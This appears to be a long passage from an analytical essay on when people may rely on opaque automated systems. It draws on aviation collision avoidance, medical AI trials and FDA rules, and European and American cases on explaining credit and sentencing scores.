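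Because near collisions are rare, these tests need many encounters. Suppose an old system allows 500 near collisions in a million simulated encounters and a new one allows 400. The new system reduces the risk by 20%, and a difference of 100 is unlikely to be chance. In 10,000 encounters, the expected numbers would be five and four, and that difference could easily be chance. ACAS X has gone through billions of virtual flight hours and produces far fewer nuisance alerts, according to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a project page from a computing centre in Massachusetts. Kochenderfer and colleagues report significant gains in safety from simulations with recorded radar data.

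These are the developers' and their partners' own assessments, and running more simulations cannot correct a mistaken model. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that earlier work assumed pilots would respond to every advisory in the same predictable way. If real pilots behave differently, the table may contain the wrong action, and a simulation with the same assumption would not reveal the error. The two researchers therefore built uncertainty about pilots' responses into the model.

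Other methods can catch errors that simulation misses. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved which advisories are safe under stated assumptions, then compared the results with a version of ACAS X still in development. They found cases where its advice conflicted with their proof, and the designers could investigate these before any airline used the system. The comparison required a precise definition of a safe entry, but no reasons for individual entries.

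The FAA began flight tests in 2013. In 2018 standards bodies in the United States and Europe published a joint performance standard for the airliner version, and the FAA later issued an order that lets manufacturers have equipment approved to that standard. Approval concerns the system's performance and does not require anyone to explain each of the 10 million states. Since manufacturers can all use the same table, investigators can know exactly which logic an aircraft carried. But any error in the table would affect every aircraft using it.

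### Raz on when obedience is reasonable

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) helps to explain the pilot's duty. On his view, one party normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying the first than by weighing those reasons himself. A pilot already has reason to avoid a collision, so if he does this more reliably by obeying TCAS, he should obey it. The BFU reached a similar conclusion when it wrote that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

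Raz adds that an instruction should be based on the reasons that apply to the person receiving it. TCAS meets this condition because it calculates how to keep the aircraft apart, which is what the pilot wants. Its instruction should then replace the pilot's own weighing of those reasons. A pilot who weighs "climb" against what the controller says and the lights he sees through the window loses much of the benefit of TCAS.

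Suppose that in 1,000 encounters TCAS would give the wrong direction 10 times and the pilot's judgement would be wrong 50 times. If he overrides TCAS whenever he disagrees with it, he will be wrong 50 times, as he would be without TCAS. He can make fewer than 10 errors only by recognising which TCAS instructions are wrong, and he usually can't do that at night with 30 seconds left.

This does not require blind obedience. Raz distinguishes large mistakes from clear ones. A long sum may be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing, while a tiny error may be obvious, such as when whole numbers add up to a fraction. A person can refuse to follow a clear mistake without checking every calculation. Similarly, the ground-proximity warning shows pilots a danger without requiring them to recalculate the other aircraft's path.

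In later work, Raz added that authority is justified only where acting correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. A person may reasonably want to choose her own spouse even if an expert would choose better. Few passengers would want their pilot to value independence over avoiding a collision.

Stephen Darwall objects that a person does not gain a right to command others just because they would do better by following her advice. An investor who ignores a brilliant financial adviser may be foolish, but he does not wrong her. The objection is stronger against a device, which cannot hold rights or answer for a bad instruction. But the pilot's duty does not depend on TCAS having rights, because regulators impose it and he owes it to his passengers and to the people in the other aircraft, whose safety depends on what he does. Raz's account explains why regulators have good grounds for imposing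 the duty, and regulators can be asked to defend it.

### What targeting lacks

Simpson would give commanders a similar duty to comply with a military planning system, but most targeting lacks the conditions that make the pilot's duty reasonable. TCAS only chooses among a few vertical manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart, and anyone can measure whether they stayed apart. Physics also limits how far an airliner can move in 30 seconds. A targeting system may have to identify a person, establish whether the law allows an attack on him and estimate who else would die. It may also have to interpret evidence such as a man's change of phone, which could have any number of explanations.

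The other aircraft also cooperates by reporting its altitude and coordinating through its own TCAS unit. In military targeting, an enemy hides and may send false signals, and a civilian in a targeted house does not know that he should correct the data. Defence against incoming missiles is closer to the pilot's case because the task is narrow, physics governs the missile's path, and the crew has only seconds to act. But the enemy can still design the next missile to defeat the system.

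Aviation also learns from its errors more easily than armies do. Flight recorders preserve what happened, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that airlines regularly use flight data to monitor TCAS advisories. The BFU published its report within two years and included what both crews said and the contradictions in official manuals. Armies have some of the same data, but they often cannot establish whom a strike killed, and they can keep their investigations secret, as the Pentagon has done with its report on Minab.

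The consequences of needless obedience differ even more. A pilot who obeys an unnecessary advisory usually loses a few hundred feet of altitude and returns to his course, while an officer who obeys a mistaken recommendation to strike may kill a family. Doing nothing could be fatal for the pilot, but the officer can often wait for another photograph. She also has a legal duty to verify the target, so she may not simply obey even a very accurate system when she has time to check.

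## Medicine: treating patients on results nobody can explain

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. Doctors still prescribe it for bipolar disorder, although nobody is sure how it steadies mood. A psychiatrist who prescribes it relies on trials in which patients on lithium relapsed less often, just as a pilot who obeys TCAS relies on test results. If such evidence is enough to justify giving someone a drug for decades, it may also be enough for acting on a diagnosis from an opaque system.

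### London's argument from medicine's own record

The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019. He argues that fields like structural engineering lead people to expect experts to explain their advice. An engineer can say why a bridge will stand because she knows nearly everything that affects it. Doctors rarely know that much about the body. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. Companies usually have a theory of why a new drug should work, yet about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

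Convincing theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because the people taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying more often.

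London adds that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with two other diseases may be unable to say exactly why, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque system finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 85, with the same number of false alarms, a hospital that insists on the readable one will miss five more cancers in every 100.

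He argues that regulators should limit even a high-scoring model to the task it was tested on, much as they license a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test it on data from several places and compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure what happens to patients. Hospitals should then keep checking its accuracy as their patients and practices change.

### What makes a process reliable

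Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that such testing can justify belief. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, hospital staff who use a system to calculate chemotherapy doses may trust a dose because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

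Durán and Jongsma adapt four indicators of a system's reliability from Durán's earlier work with Formanek. Developers can compare the system's answers with known solutions and experimental data, test whether its results depend on a questionable simplification in the model, look at which methods have succeeded or failed before, and draw on expert judgement. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) adds acceptance by communities that debate the system and try to replicate its results. Durán also defines reliability as a tendency to be right across a suitable range of cases, so a good track record is not enough, since it could come from a run of lucky guesses.

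Durán also holds that accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from other people. Given one photograph of each, the network would score the criminal higher about 95% of the time. Durán still considers it unreliable, because crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects crime with the distance between someone's eyes.

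Durán also uses this case to argue against transparency, because knowing which facial features the network relied on would not justify calling anyone a criminal. But that knowledge could have exposed the mistake. Critics noticed that in the published examples, the men without convictions tended to be smiling. If the network was measuring smiles, people would have good reason to reject it, whatever they thought about the causes of crime.

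Durán and Jongsma have a more general argument against transparency. Engineers often explain an opaque model with a second program that estimates which inputs mattered. But the second program may itself be opaque, in which case the doctor has another thing she cannot check. This is a good objection to explanations added afterwards, which can mislead in the same way as a language model's stated reasons, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent. They say that their account does not require transparency, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for reliability. Their view makes more sense if transparency is one useful indicator among several.

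In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the case for reliability compelling but still see reasons for fear. The first is that a reliable result does not tell a doctor what to do, and a doctor can believe it without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a system correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both accept the same result and want to keep the baby safe.

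### How a model differs from a drug

The strength of London's comparison depends on how much a drug trial and a software test have in common. Next year's lithium tablets will contain the same substance as this year's, and the human body will not have changed much. But a diagnostic model's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a new scanner, records symptoms differently or starts admitting different patients. Its maker may also replace the model. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally, and cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It reportedly did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

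Drugs are not perfectly stable either. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and patients in a clinic are often older and sicker than the people in the trial. Software therefore differs from drugs only in degree, which supports London's demand for continued checks and means that a trial of software may go out of date much sooner than a trial of lithium.

It is harder to know when a particular patient is an exception. Doctors do not know how lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it, that a toxic dose is not far above an effective one, and that common painkillers such as ibuprofen can raise its level in the blood. They can therefore identify patients at special risk and monitor them with blood tests. A doctor who knows only that a diagnostic system is right 90% of the time has no comparable way to recognise the other 10%. London's example shows only that a doctor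 with this kind of partial knowledge can act without a full explanation.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another model, made of rules that people could read, had learned from the same data that asthma lowered the risk of death. The doctors knew that following this rule would be dangerous. Pneumonia patients with asthma survived more often because hospitals usually treated them in intensive care straight away. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, some could have died.

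The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients and a different kind of model, which calculates a separate contribution to the risk for each factor or pair of factors. Doctors can see these contributions on a graph and correct them. The model again treated asthma as protective. It was also slightly more accurate than the opaque methods they compared it with.

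London replies that the original prediction was correct. Patients with asthma who received the usual care were less likely to die. The mistake would have been to use a prediction about treated patients to decide who needed treatment. He proposes using a model only for the question it has been tested on.

He seems right about where the mistake lay, but somebody still had to notice it. An ordinary accuracy test would not have helped, because the patients in the test data had received intensive care too, and the model would have predicted their survival correctly. A trial that sent home patients the model rated low-risk would have revealed the problem, but perhaps only after some of them had died. The doctors found it beforehand by reading one rule, which they recognised as wrong because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They might have missed a false pattern involving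 something less familiar. Being able to read the model's rules helped them catch one error easily, but it could not show that the model had no others.

### The sepsis model that hospitals had not proved

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, a company that sells electronic health record software, to warn staff which patients might be developing sepsis. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not, so guessing would give 0.5.

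In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the sepsis model covering 38,455 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.63. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, counts this result among the evidence that relying on AI can cause harm. At the threshold the hospital used, the model gave an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. An alert roughly doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis, whereas an alert from the invented drug dog multiplied the odds of finding drugs by 18.

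Most of the correct alerts also gave doctors little new information. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, doctors had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183. Another Michigan team reported in 2024 that the model did about as well as guessing when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors were already worried.

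Epic objected that hospitals needed to tune the model to their own patients before using it, and later released a revised version. But if a model needs tuning at each hospital, hospitals cannot tell from the seller's test figures how well it will work for them. Conditions can also change after tuning. In April 2020 Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts because patients with Covid were triggering so many false alarms.

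Wong's team exposed the failure with a test of accuracy that needed only the scores and the patients' records, yet the case is sometimes used to argue for explanations. London's standard would have prevented the problem if hospitals had applied it before they switched the model on, and he could fairly say that they had ignored his advice.

### MASAI: testing the system and the radiologists together

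The best evidence for London's approach comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

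*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. They are the closest available measure of missed cancers, although some may have started growing after the mammogram. The table combines these results with an earlier analysis of the same women.

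| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

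AI support cut the workload of reading mammograms by 44%. Screening with AI also found 29% more cancers, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The fall in interval cancers is less certain. Their rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, but Sánchez gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did so. It therefore showed that AI support was not much worse than standard screening at preventing interval cancers, but not that it was better.

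Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than the other group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have started with about the same number of cancers. Unless chance explains the difference, most of the extra cancers must have been ones that would have appeared later or never troubled the woman. Finding a dangerous cancer early may save her life, but finding a harmless one leads to surgery she doesn't need. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this overdiagnosis.

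Nobody had to explain the scores to obtain these results. But a radiologist still read every mammogram and could examine any area that the software marked, so the trial does not show that a hospital can safely do without radiologists. The trial tested the radiologists and the software together, which matters because a good system does not always improve its users' decisions. Sánchez reviews a trial of difficult diagnoses in which the language model GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without it.

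The trial also tested only one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads, from 12.9% to 6.5%. That looks like an improvement, but a change in scores could also alter the workload and the number of false alarms. The two versions hardly differed on cancers that appeared between screenings. A hospital that installs the new version is therefore relying partly on a trial of different software. Running another trial for years after every update would be impractical, but the hospital could run both versions on the same mammograms and investigate where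 they disagree.

### The American independent-review rule

In December 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work with ordinary medical information such as symptoms and published guidelines, and it must support a health professional by giving recommendations. It must also enable her to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding how to treat a patient.

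The FDA published this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) describes most of the policy as unchanged, although the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation. The main relaxation is for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still considers such software a device, but it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the agency has not said how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

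The FDA's examples show that its relaxed policy depends heavily on how much time a doctor has to review a recommendation. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the policy. If the same program predicts her risk over the next 24 hours, it cannot, because her doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent warning. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), also classifies sepsis alarm software as a device. It explains that people are more likely to over-rely on an automated suggestion when they have to act quickly.

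It is less clear what a doctor must be able to review. The FDA (2026) recommends that developers identify the information the software uses, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and say which patients the data came from. The software should also flag missing or unexpected information relevant to the doctor's patient. If a recommendation is based on a clinical guideline, she should be able to see the guideline's date or version so that she can look it up and decide whether it fits her patient, even if a language model wrote the rationale for the recommendation.

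A strict reading of the condition would exclude every neural network, since no doctor can follow how one reached a particular output. The FDA is less strict. It lists machine learning among the methods a developer may summarise, and says that seeing how the logic applied to the patient "will aid" a doctor's understanding. But a summary of test results is evidence about the system in general, not a reason for treating this patient. If such a summary were enough, a doctor would have to judge during an appointment whether a company had tested its software properly, which is a regulator's job. The condition makes more sense as a requirement that the doctor can check the grounds for the particular recommendation.

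### Reviewable reasons or a proven system

On this reading, the American rule lets developers justify the use of their software in two ways. They can show the doctor grounds that she can check herself, in which case the FDA does not regulate the software as a device, because she is the safeguard. If she cannot check the grounds, or has no time to, the software is a device and the developer must show the FDA that it is safe and effective. Software that analyses images always needs the second kind of justification, even when a radiologist will look at the same image.

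In a trial with 900 people, a system that detects diabetic eye disease correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, which met targets the researchers had agreed with the FDA in advance. In 2018 the FDA authorised it to give a result without a specialist reading the images. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case in the literature against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The same accuracy would not justify software that started surgery by itself, but the eye test seems defensible even though it works alone, because its task is narrow and a false alarm usually leads only to an appointment with an eye doctor.

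Treating software as a device does not guarantee evidence as strong as MASAI's. Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a trial that measures patient outcomes. Some software, including Epic's model, has been used without either FDA authorisation or grounds that doctors could readily check. The FDA first authorised an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis in 2024, years after hospitals had begun to use Epic's, and that tool came from a different company.

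The exemption also depends on what the developer intends, not on what doctors do. A program may display all its sources to a doctor who has ten minutes per patient and never opens them. She then relies on the system without checking the basis for its recommendations, and no regulator has tested it because she was expected to check. Hospitals could measure how often doctors miss unsound sources by planting errors in them during training, as a military could do to test its handlers.

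By the FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions, the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets had too little time to serve as the safeguard, so the evidence for the system would have to be stronger before anyone used it. In a hospital, the patient can still refuse the treatment even when the evidence is strong, as Simpson accepts.

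## A refused phone contract: the reasons owed to the person affected

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. Unlike a patient offered a treatment that nobody can explain, she could not turn down the recommendation. She could only ask for the company's reasons and try to get the decision reversed. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she was entitled to a better explanation than she had received, but more than five years later she was still in court trying to obtain it.

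### What the credit agency had to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) identifies the woman only as CK. Dun & Bradstreet, the agency that had assessed her, told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit. Yet the profile behind the refusal had apparently rated her unable to pay €10 a month, so the agency's explanation did not match the decision.

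After the 2019 ruling the agency told CK nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. She went back to court. A court-appointed expert thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

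The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The CJEU held that this gave CK a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for her to understand which of her data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The agency can't use the complexity of its method as an excuse. The court reasoned that CK can't properly exercise her GDPR rights to state her view and contest the decision without knowing what led to it.

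The word "actually" comes close to requiring that stated reasons be faithful. If the Vienna court confirms that the agency's two results differed, the agency must explain how it reached the one that led to the refusal. The Advocate General, who advises the CJEU before it rules, wanted CK to be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The judgment does not repeat this phrase, so although CK has a right to a true explanation, it is less certain that this includes a right to the means of testing it.

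Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court held that an agency making this claim must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about it (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

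### When the score is the decision

A credit agency can object that it only supplies a score and that somebody else refuses the customer. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, made this argument after a bank refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

The CJEU (2023) rejected the argument. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer whose score was too low, so the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

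The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a press release on the ruling, notes that the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. But an agency is no longer exempt from the rules just because a bank employee signs the refusal.

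### A secret score in a criminal sentence

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had asked for much less in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending by comparing an offender with a group of similar people. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited this among his reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

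Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighed its factors. Loomis argued that without this information he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any wrong answers. One answer listed 12 past arrests. But if the true number had been 10, he could not have known whether correcting it would change his score. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked how the program worked and got few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's offer to submit a brief.

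The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any report with COMPAS scores must warn that:

- the company keeps the weights secret;
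- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population;
- its designers intended it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons for caution but no way to work out how much caution is appropriate. If a black defendant scores 8 out of 10, the judge cannot tell from the warnings whether a fairer score would be 7 or 4.

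Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The distinction is hard to apply because a score that never affects a sentence is useless, but if it changes the outcome of a close case, the judge has in some sense relied on it. Loomis lost largely because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The judge may have been right, but people can be sure about what influenced them and still be wrong, as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment were when they denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice.

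A woman refused a €10 phone contract has a stronger claim to an explanation of her score than a man facing prison, which is odd even though the American and European cases are not strictly comparable. Loomis relied on the constitutional right to due process, and the GDPR does not cover criminal sentencing.

### An explanation that would probably be enough

Suppose an agency uses a simple points system and sends a refused customer this letter. The customer and the numbers are invented.

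> We score applicants from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to pay a monthly bill. The phone company refuses everyone who scores below 56, and you scored 47. Every applicant starts with 50 points. You gained 20 because you have paid your electricity bills on time for three years. You lost 15 because our records include an unpaid debt of €180 to an online shop, reported in March 2024. You lost 6 because you have lived at your address for only four months, and 2 because you applied for credit three times in the past six weeks. If the debt were recorded as paid, you would have lost 5 points for it instead of 15, scored 57 and got the contract. If you had lived at your address for two years and nothing else were different, you would have scored 53 and the company would still have refused you. If you have paid the debt or it is not yours, you can send us proof. You can also tell us anything else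 we should take into account. A member of staff with the power to change the decision will review your case.

This letter would probably meet the European standard. The CJEU's press release on CK's case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, and the letter's third paragraph does this. The customer can also add up the points and see that they come to 47. If they had come to 80, she would have known something was wrong with the explanation, as CK did.

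She now knows that a receipt for €180 would be enough, but not an argument about her address alone. An honest letter might also reveal things the agency would rather not discuss. The expert in CK's case listed her date of birth, address and sex among the data the agency might have used. If she had lost points for her age or neighbourhood, the letter would have to include that, and she could ask whether it was fair or even legal.

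A letter can be true and still unhelpful. The agency could have written only that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two years and had not applied for credit elsewhere, assuming those changes together would have earned her enough points. She could not have changed either fact, and she would never have learned about the debt.

### Whether an opaque model allows a truthful answer

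If the agency used a large neural network, nobody could write the second paragraph of the letter, because the network has no list of points to copy. But the agency could still write the third. It could keep the version of the network that scored her, change the debt from unpaid to paid, run the network again and report the new score. As long as the network gives the same score to the same data, that is the score she would have received if the debt had been recorded as paid, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

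The agency would have to run the test on her own data, because in such a model the effect of one fact often depends on the others. Suppose paying off a debt adds 12 points for people who have lived in one place for years but only 4 for people who have just moved. The average gain might be 10 points, but the agency would be wrong to promise her 10 in its letter.

There may also be no single change that would have led to acceptance. A model with 300 inputs has 44,850 possible pairs of inputs to change, and many of those changes make no sense. For example, a computer can set the number of unpaid debts to zero while leaving the date of the last unpaid debt at March 2024, but no real customer has such a record. The agency therefore has to choose changes that could really happen, preferably ones the customer could check or bring about.

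A language model could write the letter, but the agency would have to take the reasons from tests of the scoring model. Those tests show only which facts mattered, not why a recent move counts against the applicant. It isn't clear whether that would satisfy a court. The CJEU said that a national court "could" find it sufficient to explain how different data would have changed the result, but it also required an account of the principles applied.

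If an agency can't provide that account, it should use a simpler model. London argued against this in medicine because a simpler model might miss cancers. For a €10 phone contract, a slightly less accurate model might leave the company with a few unpaid bills, which is worth accepting so that customers can correct mistakes.

### Vredenburgh's argument and a reply

In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to such explanations, whatever the law provides. On her account, people have a right when they share an important interest, something regularly threatens it, and protecting it without too great a burden requires a limit on the powerful. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to argue for one's own interests to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. A customer who knows the rules can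 pay off a debt before she applies. If the agency then refuses her because of somebody else's debt, she can show that it has made a mistake.

According to Vredenburgh, this interest matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically leave them. Credit scoring seems to qualify, since CK did not choose Dun & Bradstreet and could hardly live without a phone. Vredenburgh holds that people in this position need both a causal explanation of how the rules led to the result in their case and a normative explanation of what is supposed to justify those rules. The invented letter gives only the causal explanation, because the agency never says why a recent move should count against anyone.

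Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, replies that the explanations people want for these reasons may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. An auditor could check, for example, how often an agency's scores are wrong and whether the errors fall mostly on one group. This could expose an unfair pattern that no individual customer would notice, since each sees only her own letter.

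But outcomes are unusually hard to measure here. The company does not learn whether the people it refused would have paid, just as police do not learn about the drugs a dog misses. It could find out by accepting a random 2% of those it would normally refuse, which would be cheap at €10 a month. Even then, a finding that 95% of refusals were justified would not help a customer in the other 5%. She could appeal without an explanation, but she would not know whether to send a receipt, a lease or a birth certificate. Taylor's point is stronger against the demand for a normative explanation, because an opaque model may rely on a pattern that predicts unpaid bills even though no one knows a good reason for it.

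Explanations can also help customers raise their scores without becoming any more likely to pay, a problem that outcome tests largely avoid. If customers learn that three credit applications lose them points, for example, some will wait a few weeks between applications. An agency can limit this by basing its scores on things that matter, such as paid bills, so that the easiest way to improve a score is to behave better.

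### Article 86 and the rules in 2026

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The decision must significantly affect the applicant and be based on the output of a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk areas, which include credit scoring. The applicant must also believe that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely mainly on the GDPR. A simple points system written entirely by people might not count as AI under the Act.

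The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no separate one. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date for the listed areas is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it has probably applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system seem to be among those postponed, so a bank could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

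In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, so that a company could treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the amendments to the AI Act and needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Britain has already gone further, and since February 2026 its law has allowed most fully automated decisions that do not use sensitive data, provided that people can find out about them, comment on them, contest them and get a human to intervene.

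### People who cannot contest beforehand

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 86 would therefore give no rights to a man whom a European army's software had marked as a fighter, even if that software used the same methods as a credit agency's.

A right to contest the score in advance would make little sense for him. If he were a fighter, an army that told him his score and what had raised it would be giving him time to escape and showing him how to avoid detection. The law of armed conflict requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, but this warning lets people leave without giving them a chance to dispute the target.

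An army that can't ask the people affected by a strike lacks the easiest source of corrections that a credit agency has. A customer will search her papers for a €180 receipt because she wants the contract, and any parent in Minab could have told the Americans that the building was a school. Someone in the army therefore has to look for the evidence that the people affected would have offered, and needs enough time to search and the authority to stop the strike if the evidence is found. This could be an officer who had no part in proposing the target.

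After a strike, survivors and relatives can dispute what the army believed, but only if it kept a record of the decision and someone outside the chain of command can read it. MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that the public must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs it. Armies have better reasons for secrecy than credit agencies do, since naming an informant could get him killed. But the European approach to trade secrets could work here too, with the army showing everything to a judge or independent investigator, who would decide how much the family could see. Such a review could lead to compensation, a prosecution or a corrected database, but it could not reverse the strike. So before attacking, the army has to do much of the checking that a phone company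 can leave until a customer complains.

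## What the cases share, and a standard built from them

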